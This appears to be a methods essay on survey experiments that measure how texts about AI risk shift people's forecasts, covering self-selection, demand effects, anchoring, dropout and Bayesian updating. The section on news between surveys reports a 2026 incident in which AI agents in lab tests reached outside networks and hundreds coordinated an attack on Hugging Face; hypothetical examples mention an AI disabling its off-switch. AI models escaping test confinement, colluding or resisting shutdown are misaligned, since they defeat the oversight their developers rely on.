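The formulas for choosers and the rest work only when there are two options. Suppose participants can choose a warning, a reassuring essay or an article on beekeeping, and the researcher wants to know how the reassuring essay would affect people who prefer the warning. The average forecast among people assigned the reassuring essay combines three groups, defined by what they would have chosen. In the choice arm, only those who prefer the reassuring essay read it, so the researcher learns that group's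 average forecast after reading it but not the other two groups' averages. This leaves one equation with two unknowns, where two options would leave only one unknown. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2019) proves the result for any number of options above two.

Researchers can learn more by asking everyone what they would choose before assigning them to an arm. De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues did this with 7,298 Americans in *Persuading the Enemy* (2019). They first asked participants whether they would choose to read an article from the conservative Fox News, the liberal MSNBC or the Food Network. Participants then answered unrelated questions and did other tasks, so that they would be less likely to repeat their first choice just to be consistent. Next, the researchers randomly assigned half of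 them to choose an article and half to read one picked at random. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical except that one opposed legalising marijuana and the other supported it.

Afterward, the researchers combined ten questions about marijuana and other drugs into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the choice arm, people who read the Fox article scored 0.16 higher than people who read the MSNBC one. The forced arm shows how much difference the articles themselves made:

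| Preferred source | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
|---|---|
| Food Network | +0.04 |
| Fox News | +0.035 |
| MSNBC | +0.018 (not significant) |

The effects were about a ninth to a quarter of the 0.16 gap, so most of the gap reflected who chose each article. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues estimate that giving both groups the other side's article would shrink the gap from 0.16 to 0.10. They found broadly similar results in studies of military strikes, fracking and charter schools.

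A study of AI risk could use the same design with the warning, the reassuring essay and the beekeeping article. It would show whether the warning mainly changes the beliefs of people who would choose to read it or of people who would choose the beekeeping article.

### When people don't choose what they said they would

This design relies on people knowing what they would choose. In the marijuana study, between 81% and 84% of the people in the choice arm picked the source they had named earlier. Those who switched may differ from the others in other ways. In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, 3,023 Americans watched clips from political or entertainment programmes and rated them on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who chose a political programme from their own side, the average rating was 0.67 for those who had earlier said they would choose it and 0.60 for those who had said they would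 choose entertainment.

Researchers can deal with this by calculating bounds, which are the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data. Suppose 80% of people who say they would choose a warning about AI do choose it, while the other 20% choose an essay about beekeeping instead. Assume nobody else chooses the warning. People who choose the warning give an average forecast of 20% after reading it. The researcher needs to know what they would have forecast after reading the reassuring essay instead.

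In the forced arm, people who said they would choose the warning but had to read the reassuring essay forecast 17% on average. Taken at face value, this means that reading the warning instead of the reassuring essay has an effect of 3 points. But a fifth of these people would have switched to beekeeping if given the choice, and the researcher doesn't know which ones.

If all the switchers answered 0%, the real choosers must have averaged 21.25%, because 0.8 × 21.25 = 17. The effect of the warning would then be −1.25 points. At the other extreme, if the switchers averaged 85%, the real choosers must have averaged 0%, and the effect would be 20 points. So without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any effect from −1.25 to 20 points.

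Both extremes are implausible. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating bounds that assume a limit, ρ (rho), on the difference between the average answers of people who say they would choose a text and people who actually choose it. If ρ is 2 points, the actual choosers would have averaged between 15% and 19% after the reassuring essay, so the warning's effect is between 1 and 5 points. An effect of zero is possible only if ρ is at least 3 points, and readers can judge whether a difference that large is likely.

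Participants' initial forecasts would help in judging how far the essay could plausibly move switchers, since the researcher can see who switches in the choice arm. If switchers and real choosers both started at about 18%, it's hard to believe that one short essay would move the switchers to 0% or 85%.

The bounds were less reassuring in the marijuana study. Without assumptions, none of the effects was statistically significant. For people who preferred the Food Network, an effect of zero became possible at a ρ of 0.02, or 0.01 after allowing for chance. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues cautiously conclude that their findings hold under reasonable but not large violations of the assumption. That seems slightly generous, since 0.02 is only an eighth of the gap between people who chose Fox and people who chose MSNBC. The evidence that self-selection explains most of that gap is stronger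 than the evidence about which group the articles persuaded most.

Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues found in *Media Measurement Matters* that how researchers measure media preferences can change their conclusions about persuasion. When they used stated preferences, it seemed possible that sources from the opposing side could persuade people. When they measured the news people actually consumed, those with the most one-sided habits changed their attitudes little, and mainly in response to sources from their own side. Stated preferences could also mislead in a study of AI risk, since someone who says they would read a long warning may never have finished one.

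### Encouraging people to read

Some information takes too long to assign in a survey. Researchers can't make a random half of the public watch a documentary or read a book, but they can make it easier. In an encouragement design, they randomly choose who receives a nudge, such as a reminder or a free ticket, and later survey everyone, whether or not they took it up. The formula is:

effect = (average forecast with nudge − average forecast without nudge) / (share who watched with nudge − share who watched without nudge)

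Suppose researchers offer half of a large sample free tickets to a documentary about AI risk. A month later, 35% of those offered tickets have seen it, compared with 10% of the others. The two groups' average forecasts are 16% and 15%, respectively. Dividing the 1-point difference in forecasts by the 0.25 difference in the share who saw the film gives an estimated effect of 4 points.

This estimate applies to the 25% of the sample who watched the film only because of the ticket. About 10% would have watched it anyway and 65% wouldn't have watched even with a ticket, so the offer doesn't change whether either group watches. The formula also assumes that nobody avoids the film because of the offer. The encouragement design doesn't estimate the film's effect on the 10% who would have watched anyway, who are the closest equivalent to the choosers in the three-arm design.

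The most important assumption is that the nudge doesn't itself change anyone's forecast. People offered a free ticket might infer that AI must be dangerous if someone is paying for them to learn about it. If the offer alone raises everyone's forecast by 0.4 points, only 0.6 of the 1-point difference comes from the film. The film's true effect is then 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4 points, but the formula still gives 4, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies the nudge's own effect by four.

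Researchers can test this assumption by giving a third random group tickets that are valid only after the survey. If this group's forecasts differ from those of people without an offer, the offer itself must affect forecasts. "Free cinema ticket" is a better wording for the offer than "Find out why AI researchers are afraid", because the second already makes an argument about AI risk.

The organisers advertised the Harvard event to a bookshop's mailing list, so they could have used an encouragement design by sending personal invitations to a random half of the list and later surveying both halves. But if the invitations had raised attendance from 1% to 3%, and the event had raised the extra attendees' forecasts by 6 points, the average forecasts of the two halves would have differed by only 0.12 points. This would be hard to detect even with a very large survey. Encouragement designs are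 practical only when the encouragement leads many people to watch or read.

### Adjusting for measured traits

Without random assignment, researchers can try to compare readers with similar non-readers, either by matching people on age, education and first forecast or by including these traits in a regression. This usually helps. In the three-arm example, choosers were 20 points more worried than the rest before they read anything, and adjusting for first forecasts could remove much of that gap.

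However, adjustment can't remove differences in traits that nobody measured. Suppose readers and non-readers of a book on AI risk both started at 10%, and a month later the readers average 15% while the non-readers still average 10%. The adjusted effect is 5 points. But many of the readers have friends who work on AI safety and often talk about it, and those conversations alone would have raised the readers' average to 13%, so the book's effect was only 2 points. Asking about friends would fix this error, but readers could still differ in other traits that the researcher didn't think of.

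Obvious traits such as party can also be poor predictors of what people choose. In the marijuana study, 45% of Democrats in the choice arm chose MSNBC, but 24% chose Fox News. Comparing these two groups would hold party constant, but Democrats who go against their party's usual preference probably differ in other ways from those who follow it. Random assignment balances such differences on average, even if researchers don't know why they exist.

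Adjusting for a trait that the reading has changed can even introduce an error. At Harvard, familiarity was measured after the event, so the event may have affected it. Adjusting for how worried people feel after reading an essay would be worse. If the essay raises forecasts by making people more worried, comparing equally worried readers and non-readers would hide most of its effect.

A three-arm study lets a researcher check how well adjustment works. In the earlier example, the three arms give an effect of 2.5 points on choosers. The researcher can then compare readers and non-readers within the choice arm alone, adjusting for every trait in the survey. If the result is close to 2.5 points, the traits capture most of the relevant differences between readers and non-readers for that text. If it is 8 points, the traits miss something important, and the researcher should be wary of similar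 adjustments in studies without random assignment. A close match could still be a coincidence, and the same traits might not be enough for another text.

### People and reading outside the study

Random assignment makes the arms comparable, but it doesn't make the sample resemble the public. Researchers often correct for known differences by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Suppose an essay raises forecasts by 2 points among graduates and 6 points among everyone else. If 80% of the sample are graduates, the average effect in the sample is 2.8 points. If only 40% of the public are graduates, the weighted estimate for the public is 4.4 points.

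This assumes that graduates who join studies respond like graduates who don't, and that the same is true of non-graduates. No experiment on participants can test that assumption. In the survey of machine learning experts that compared longer readings, about 10% of the people invited took part. If an essay raised the forecasts of a group that made up 10% of those invited by 5 points, and its effect on the other 90% could be anywhere from 0 to 5 points, its average effect on everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 points. Recruiting a sample that matches the census, as De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues tried to do, helps only with the traits the census records.

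These designs also measure only the effect of one more text, not the effect of all the reading people have already done. The choosers in the three-arm example started at 27%, and the essay raised their forecasts by only 2.5 points. Earlier articles might have raised their forecasts from 10% to 27%, leaving little for this essay to add. Alternatively, the choosers might have been worried from the start and read the articles for that reason. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so the small increase doesn't show that reading about AI risk has little effect on the people who seek it out.

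The Harvard survey can't separate the effect of reading from the kind of person who reads either, because it covered only people who chose to attend a talk. Before the event, attendees who had heard a great deal about AI risk gave estimates similar to those of newcomers. Their earlier reading may have had little effect, or the two groups may have come for different reasons. Newcomers who attend such a talk may be unusually worried, while people who follow the subject closely may attend out of professional interest. Among people who stayed at home, those more familiar with AI risk might have had much higher estimates than the others.

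To measure the effect of months of reading, a researcher would have to randomly change how much people read. The researcher could come closest by offering a random half of a sample a free year of a newsletter about AI risk and surveying everyone at the end. This would estimate the effect on people who read the newsletter because it was free, but not on people who already seek out articles about AI risk, since they would find them with or without the offer.

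## Telling a change of belief from a change of answer

A participant's second forecast can differ from the first even if their beliefs haven't changed. They may have forgotten their first number, guessed what the researcher hopes for, or copied a figure from the text. Some of these causes equally affect participants who read the text and those who didn't, so comparing the two groups removes their effect. When a cause affects only the readers, random assignment shows that the text changed people's answers, but not that it changed their beliefs.

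### People can't reproduce their own numbers

Retest noise is the difference between two answers from the same person when nothing relevant has happened in between. Evidence from a related kind of question suggests that it is large. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), an audit of financial advice from language models, examines how consistently people rate their willingness to take financial risks. In a Berlin sample, about one person in three gave a second rating at least two points away from their first on a scale from 0 to 10, and half of them differed by three points or more. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.54. It was 0.47 in a panel of 3,712 American households, but those interviews took place in 2007 and 2009, and the financial crisis in between probably changed some people's real attitudes.

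Suppose that forecasts of AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, and that two forecasts from the same person have a correlation of 0.8 when they read nothing in between. The change from the first forecast to the second has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.95. About a third of participants would multiply or divide their odds by more than 2.6 without having learned anything. An essay that raised everyone's odds by half would add 0.41 to their log-odds, so nobody could tell from one reader's answers whether it had worked. But with 400 people in each arm, the margin of error on the average effect is about 0.13, and the essay's effect would be easy to detect.

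Retest noise therefore does most damage when researchers count the people who changed their answers. These results are invented:

| Arm | Raised | Lowered | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| No text | 15% | 15% | 70% |

The first row shows that 45% of readers changed their answers, but the second shows that 30% of people do so without new information, so the first row alone would overstate how many readers updated their beliefs. To measure this background rate, a study needs an arm whose members answer twice and receive no information. They should use the same response format as the readers, since a slider alone produced extra changes in the AI Impacts poll, and spend the same time on an unrelated task between the two questions.

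### Extreme answers drift inward

Noise causes a bias when researchers select people based on their first answers. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 800 usually put the risk at 10% and 200 usually put it at 40%. On any given day, a tenth of each group gives the other group's answer because of a passing mood or a slip. In the first survey, 260 people answer 40%, but 80 of them usually say 10%.

The researcher gives these 260 people a reassuring essay that has no effect. The 80 return to an average of 13%, the other 180 average 37%, and the average for all 260 falls from 40% to 29.6%. The 740 people who first answered 10% read a warning that also has no effect, and their average rises to 13.6%. The average for all 1,000 people is 17.8% both times, but when the two groups are examined separately, both essays appear to have worked and the groups appear to have moved closer together.

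The expected second answer in this example follows a simple formula, where r is the correlation between the two answers:

expected second answer = group average + r × (first answer − group average)

Here r is 0.53, close to the figure from Berlin. The formula also shows how noise can look like learning from experts. If the researcher had told everyone that experts put the risk at 17.8%, and everyone had ignored this, the apparent learning rate would still have been 0.47 (1 − 0.53).

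Random assignment within the selected group solves the problem, because worried people's answers move toward the average by the same amount whether or not they read the essay. If that isn't possible, the researcher can select people with one survey and use a second survey as the baseline. In the example, the 260 worried people would average 29.6% in the second survey and again after reading the essay, correctly showing no effect.

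### Answers meant to please the researcher

Someone who has just read a warning about AI can guess that the researcher expects a higher number. Someone who read about beekeeping has no such hint. This demand effect therefore differs between the arms:

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the essay arm − demand effect in the comparison arm

The two demand effects cancel only if they are equal. The sham argument about music in the AI Impacts poll is a better comparison than an opposing essay because its readers also expected a warning. With an opposing essay, a participant who wants to please would raise their forecast after the warning and lower it after the reassurance, so the two demand effects would add up.

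One solution comes from de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*: put the pressure on participants openly and measure how far it moves them. The researcher randomly splits each arm in two. One half reads, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will give a higher probability than they normally would", and the other half reads the same sentence with "lower". Neither is a lie, because the researcher does expect each sentence to have that effect on the people who see it. Suppose the average second forecasts are:

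| Arm | Told "higher" | Told "lower" |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 17% | 15% |
| Beekeeping | 12.5% | 11.5% |

The smallest effect compatible with these numbers is 15 − 12.5 = 2.5 points, and the largest is 17 − 11.5 = 5.5 points. Even the smallest is above zero, so a wish to please can't explain the whole effect, though chance still might.

The method assumes that people don't do the opposite of what the researcher wants, and that the open request is at least as strong as any hint in the study itself. de Quidt and colleagues checked the first assumption by having people choose first without a request and then with one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved the other way. Nobody can test the second assumption directly, because it concerns what people would have answered without any hint.

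They applied the method to eleven standard economic tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, in experiments with about 19,000 people. Answers under the two opposite requests differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average. The difference rose to 0.6 when they used a stronger request, telling people they would "do us a favor" by doing more or less than normal. Paying people for their choices did not make them less responsive to the requests, which is mildly reassuring for studies that can't pay for accuracy. But none of the tasks involved forecasting a catastrophe. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the two differences correspond to 2.6 and 12 points, both larger than the average rise of 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll.

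In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested whether participants who know a study's hypothesis help to confirm it. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a randomly chosen group what the researchers expected. Telling them this did not noticeably change the results. Offering 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis sometimes changed them on Mechanical Turk, a website where many people regularly do paid surveys. In one experiment there, the payment increased the measured effect by 14 percentage points. It had no detectable effect in two samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

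Many participants evidently hadn't taken in the hypothesis even after the researchers stated it. A 2019 blog post, *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention*, discusses the suggestion that this inattention is the only reason demand effects were absent. If so, the result is less reassuring, because people who ignore a one-sentence hypothesis may also ignore the essay, and those who read carefully would be most able to please the researcher.

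Mummolo and Peterson looked separately at participants who had guessed the purpose of one experiment. These participants showed effects 6 points larger in the next experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference was real and came entirely from a wish to please, demand would have inflated the average effect by two or three percentage points. They conclude that demand effects are unlikely to matter except in studies of very small effects, but many effects of short texts about AI risk are that small.

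The results also come from online surveys, where participants never meet the researcher, whereas the Harvard audience had just spent an hour in a room with Soares. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude in their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, that good design is normally enough and that bounds work well when doubts remain. For an online study of AI risk, that would mean neutral instructions, a comparison text that gives a similar hint, and open requests made to a random part of the sample.

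### Numbers that pull answers toward them

Anchoring occurs when people shift their answers toward a number they have seen, even though it gives them no reason to change their minds. The expert-opinion argument in the AI Impacts poll, which included a figure of 5%, could have had this effect. Participants who lowered their answers toward 5% may have trusted the experts, or they may have had no firm view and used the last number they saw.

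A researcher can separate anchoring from a response to the experts' opinion by showing one group the experts' 5% forecast and showing another group a 5% that they are told a computer picked at random. The second group says whether the true probability is higher or lower than 5% before giving a forecast. Suppose people average 24% when they see no number, 22% when they see the random number, and 18% when they see the experts' number. Anchoring then explains 2 points of the 6-point drop, and the other 4 come from knowing that the number is an expert forecast. This may underestimate anchoring, since people can dismiss a random number more easily than a plausible one.

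Asking about the risk in another format can also test whether a belief has changed. Someone who answers 5% but also says that AI catastrophe is more likely than rolling a six on a die (about 17%) has probably copied the number without believing it. If participants read an essay that makes an argument, the simplest way to prevent this is to remove every probability from the essay.

### When the first answer holds back the second

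People who have just written down 5% may repeat that number to look consistent, even if a text has persuaded them. To avoid this, the researcher can ask for a forecast only after the reading and compare readers with non-readers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared the two approaches in six experiments in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (2021). They concluded that asking before and after makes estimates much more precise with little distortion, and recommended doing so whenever possible.

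Adjusting for people's first forecasts can make a study much more precise. If the correlation between first and second forecasts within each arm is 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance in second forecasts. A study of 360 people who answer twice is then as precise as one of 1,000 people who answer once. If the correlation is 0.5, the same precision requires 750 people who answer twice.

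However, *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that all six experiments used convenience samples of relatively experienced survey-takers. A larger test, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, randomly varied the design of six classic experiments among 13,163 Americans. Asking beforehand consistently made the effects smaller, but only slightly.

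Asking a first question is usually worthwhile even if it shrinks the measured effect somewhat. If it shrank an essay's effect by a tenth, from 4 points to 3.6, a study would need about 444 people instead of 360, still far fewer than the 1,000 needed without a first question. The shrinkage matters more when a researcher wants to claim that an essay had no effect, because a habit of repeating the first answer would push the result toward zero.

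Each study could check this by asking a random half of each arm for a first forecast, but detecting a difference of 0.4 points would take more than 200,000 participants if forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points. Most researchers will therefore have to rely on the pooled evidence. A check with fewer participants could still reveal a severe problem, such as a first question that halves the effect of a very persuasive text.

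### People who leave before the end

Asking twice makes a survey longer, and *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* notes that the gain in precision assumes the extra length doesn't make participants drop out. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.8, losing 64% of participants would cancel the gain, but if it is 0.5, losing 25% would be enough.

A worse problem arises if different kinds of people drop out of each arm. Suppose 500 people begin in each. In the essay arm, 450 finish, with an average forecast of 16%. In the beekeeping arm, 475 finish, with an average of 12%. The 4-point difference could overstate the essay's effect if the extra 25 people who abandoned the essay were sceptics who disliked it.

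The most cautious approach is to fill in the most extreme possible answers for the missing people. If everyone who left the essay arm would have said 0% and everyone who left the beekeeping arm would have said 100%, the effect is −2 points. The reverse gives +13 points. These bounds need no assumptions, but they are too wide to be useful here.

Trimming gives narrower bounds but assumes that anyone who would finish the essay would also finish the article on beekeeping. The beekeeping arm then contains about 25 extra people who would have abandoned the essay. The researcher doesn't know who they are, so the bounds come from the two extreme cases. Removing the 25 lowest forecasts, all 0%, raises that arm's average to 12.7%, while removing the 25 highest, which average 70%, lowers it to 8.8%. The effect on people who would finish whichever text they were given is therefore between 3.3 and 7.2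 points.

A third option is to assume that everyone who left kept their first forecast, as Boissin and colleagues did in their chatbot study. If those forecasts averaged 10% in both arms, the effect would be 3.5 points. The assumption is reasonable for people who never read the essay, but not for someone who finished it and then closed the survey because it alarmed them.

Preventing dropout is better than any of these calculations. Researchers can ask the dull questions before random assignment, so that impatient people leave before they are assigned to an arm, and can make both texts equally long. In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, fewer than 2% of participants dropped out on average, and the rate didn't differ between arms given different requests.

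### Asking again weeks later

A useful test of all the earlier explanations is to have someone else ask the question again a month later, when politeness and anchoring should have little influence on the answer. The question should appear in what looks like a separate study, with a different title and layout and with questions about pandemics and nuclear war, because participants who recognise it may try to repeat their earlier answer. The researcher can state in the consent form that participants may receive further surveys, without identifying which ones are connected, and explain the connection at the end.

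The earlier questions can also affect the delayed answer. Mummolo and Peterson mention a political framing experiment in which Druckman and Leeper asked a key question only in the final survey, so that participants wouldn't feel pressure to keep their opinions stable. A study of AI risk could leave out the immediate question for a random part of each arm. If those people show the same effect a month later as people who were asked twice, memory of an earlier answer doesn't explain why the effect lasted.

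One follow-up can't show how an effect fades. Suppose an essay raises forecasts by 4 points immediately and by 2 points after four weeks. The effect may be halving every four weeks, in which case almost nothing will remain after a year. Or 2 of the original points may have been politeness that disappeared within a day, and the other 2 a lasting change of belief. A second follow-up after eight weeks would distinguish these possibilities, since the effect would be 1 point in the first case and still 2 in the second.

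Follow-ups require large samples. Detecting an effect of 2 points takes four times as many people as detecting one of 4 points, and if only half of them return, the researcher must start with eight times as many. A fading effect doesn't prove that the first change was insincere, because someone who was honestly persuaded in March may have forgotten the argument by May.

### News between the two questions

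A long gap between surveys gives news events time to change participants' forecasts. In July 2026, the public learned that AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also accessed outside networks during tests. A study that asked for forecasts in early July, sent participants an essay and asked again in August would have measured the combined effect of the essay and the news.

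A comparison group that answered on the same days would remove the effect of the news from the estimate, but the news might still change how much an essay moves forecasts. For example, an essay arguing that AI agents could cooperate to escape human control might raise forecasts from 10% to 14% in June. By August, non-readers might also say 14% because they had heard the same argument on television. The study would then correctly find that the essay had no effect in August, but this would be a poor guide to its effect in other months.

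If such news breaks during a survey, the researcher may be able to measure the effect of the news itself by comparing people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández examine studies of this kind in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*. *Unexpected Event during Survey Design Framework* lists the main conditions: nobody anticipated the event, nothing else relevant happened at the same time, the two groups are comparable, and everyone in the later group was exposed to the event.

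The Hugging Face attack meets the first condition for most of the public, but the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta make the second hard to satisfy. A researcher could limit the comparison to the few days before those disclosures, but the sample would be much smaller. Otherwise, the comparison measures the combined effect of several pieces of bad news.

The date of exposure is also unclear. Cotra, one of the attack's outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she at first assumed a few agents had broken out separately. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating and that 700 of them had joined the attack, but these findings became public only in late August. People who heard the news in July had therefore learned something different from people who heard it in September, and many others had probably heard neither version.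 If 40% of the later group know about the attack and the groups differ by 2 points, the effect on those who know is 5 points, assuming the news had no effect on the rest.

People who answer a survey before a news event can differ from those who answer after it, even if nobody chose when to answer. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?* warns that when interviewers move from region to region, the people interviewed before and after an event live in different places. Online surveys have a similar problem if some groups respond faster than others. Suppose graduates' average estimate of the risk is 8% and everyone else's is 14%. If graduates make up 60% of those who answer before the news and 40% of those who answer after it, the average rises from 10.4% to 11.6% though no one has changed their mind. Alarming news could also affect who agrees to take a survey about AI.

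These problems are common enough to distort the usual statistics. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* describes more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries, in which the standard methods produced false positives at more than twice the intended rate of 5%. Researchers can guard against this by running the same comparison on many dates when nothing happened. If one in seven of those dates shows a gap as large as July's, the July result is weak evidence that the attack changed anyone's beliefs.

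Polls taken after a news event can't substitute for a survey that was already running. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 63% of 2,064 American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Public First surveyed them for Politico from 13 to 15 September, while warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone were in the headlines. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two polls asked different questions of different people, so the ten-point difference doesn't show that concern rose in those two weeks. Neither poll shows what its respondents would have said before the warnings.

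A panel that answers the same questions regularly provides that earlier answer. Bargsted (2025), in *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, explores how to combine panel data with the timing of unexpected events. With a monthly panel such as LEAP, a researcher could compare how much each member's forecasts changed across July with how much they normally change in quieter months. Members who answered before the news in July could serve as a comparison group for those who answered after it. The researcher should also ask members whether they had heard of the attack, but only after they give their forecasts, since some would learn of it from the question.

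## Comparing updates with what Bayes' rule requires

Comparing an essay's readers with non-readers can show that the essay changed people's forecasts, but not whether the change was too large or too small. In the AI Impacts poll, the average estimate started at 24%, and the genuine arguments raised it by about 1.3 points. For someone at 24%, Bayes' rule would require a change of that size if the arguments had a likelihood ratio of 1.07. A ratio of 2 would require a move to 39%, and a ratio of 1 would require no change.

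### The log-odds regression

When experimenters know the likelihood ratio, they usually analyse updates with a regression that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, uses it to organise several decades of experiments:

log posterior odds = a + c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds + error

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, a is 0 and both c and d are 1. If c is below 1, people treat the evidence as weaker than it is, and if c is above 1, they treat it as stronger. If d is below 1, they give too little weight to what they believed beforehand, an error called base-rate neglect. The table shows what happens to someone who starts at 5% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, when a is 0:

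| c | d | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 8.4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 22.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 14.1% |

In the last row, the two errors almost cancel, so the person looks like a good Bayesian. To estimate c and d separately, a researcher needs evidence of different strengths and participants with different priors. If everyone reads the same essay, its likelihood ratio doesn't vary, so the regression can't separate c from the constant.

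Base-rate neglect pulls forecasts toward 50%, which raises most people's forecasts of AI catastrophe because they start below 50%. If d, the weight on the prior log odds, is 0.8, even an essay with no evidential value would move someone from 5% to 8.7%. Random variation between a person's repeated answers can produce the same pattern, so researchers should also estimate d among people who read nothing. If d is 0.8 in both groups, the essay didn't cause people to neglect their priors.

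### Weak and strong evidence in the laboratory

In the standard experiment, participants learn what two urns contain, see chips drawn from one of them and judge which urn it is. The psychologist Ward Edwards gave an example in which one urn is 70% red, the other is 70% blue, and twelve draws produce eight red chips and four blue. Most people put the chance that the chips came from the mostly red urn at 70% or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

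Benjamin combined 16 papers on problems of this kind. When the urns were equally likely beforehand, the average c was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid participants. At 0.38, people respond to a likelihood ratio of 30 as if it were 3.6. People also tend to give priors too little weight. Five experiments that varied the priors found this, though two found the opposite.

People underreact most when there is a lot of evidence, partly because they attend to proportions and neglect the size of the sample. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked "X" and the other with one-third. They asked different groups about samples of different sizes:

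| Cards marked "X" | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 68% | 80% |
| 8 of 12 | 70% | 94% |
| 40 of 60 | 70% | 99.9999% |

Readers of an essay on AI may respond about equally whether 4 of 6 tests or 40 of 60 give a dangerous result.

These experiments mostly used strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) tested much weaker evidence by showing 500 people a single card from one of two decks. People underreacted when the decks were very different, but overreacted when the more common suit made up less than about 60% of each deck (a likelihood ratio below 1.5). With very weak evidence, they responded as if it were twice as strong as it was.

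The same pattern appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after it scored. A basket changes that chance only a little in the first quarter but a lot late in the fourth. Fans overreacted early and underreacted at the end, compared with an estimate based on data from real games.

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they respond as if its strength were closer to average. Arguments about AI risk fit this description well, and if the explanation applies to them, even a rise of 1.3 points could be an overreaction. But the explanation also assumes that people pay attention to the evidence, and 65% of participants in the AI Impacts poll didn't change their answers at all.

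### Finding or replacing the likelihood ratio

Unlike a draw from a deck of cards, an argument about AI has no known likelihood ratio. One solution is to ask participants to estimate it. Suppose a report will reveal whether an AI system disabled its off-switch in a test. Before participants read it, the researcher asks how likely the system would be to disable the switch in a world headed for AI catastrophe and in a world that isn't. A participant who answers 60% and 20% has given a likelihood ratio of 3. If the system did disable the switch and she raises her probability of catastrophe from 5% to 8.4%, her c is 0.5, so she updated less than her own likelihood ratio requires.

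This method can distinguish people who misjudge how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis from people who judge this correctly but update by the wrong amount. In Edwards's example, the chance of drawing exactly eight red chips and four blue is 23.1% from the mostly red urn and 0.8% from the other. Someone who thinks these probabilities are 20% and 7% should put the chance of the mostly red urn at 74%, which is about what people say. Benjamin reports some evidence that people misjudge such probabilities. When asked to predict samples of eight draws, people gave too much probability to unlikely results, though the way the experimenters asked may explain part of this.

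A participant's own likelihood ratio can be used to check only whether her beliefs are consistent. Someone who thinks the result is equally likely in both worlds passes the test by ignoring the report, even if that judgement is unreasonable. The ratio is also unstable when probabilities are small, since answering 1% instead of 2% for the safe world doubles it. For a purely theoretical essay, few people could estimate these probabilities at all.

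Researchers can instead create evidence of known reliability. They can't do this for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but they can for a narrower one, such as whether an AI system disabled its off switch. If a computer gives participants the correct answer 75% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3 (75% divided by 25%).

Such a task can help interpret people's responses to an essay if c is the same for all evidence. Suppose a participant moves from 50% to 65% after a "yes" from the computer, which gives her a c of 0.56. If an essay then multiplies her odds of catastrophe by 1.5, she apparently considers it evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2. However, the card and basketball experiments suggest that c falls as evidence gets stronger.

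### A test that needs no likelihood ratio

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Augenblick and Rabin propose a test that uses only a series of forecasts. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes between consecutive forecasts, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever evidence arrives.

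Suppose someone's successive forecasts of AI catastrophe are 10%, 20% and 10%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at both the start and the end, so it has not fallen.

But a perfect Bayesian can easily produce this path. Imagine that a first piece of news will move her from 10% to either 0% or 20%, with equal probability. If she reaches 20%, a second piece will move her to either 10% or 30%, again with equal probability. There are three possible paths:

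| Path | Probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0%, 0% | 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10%, 20%, 10% | 1/4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 1/4 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Average | | 0.015 | 0.015 |

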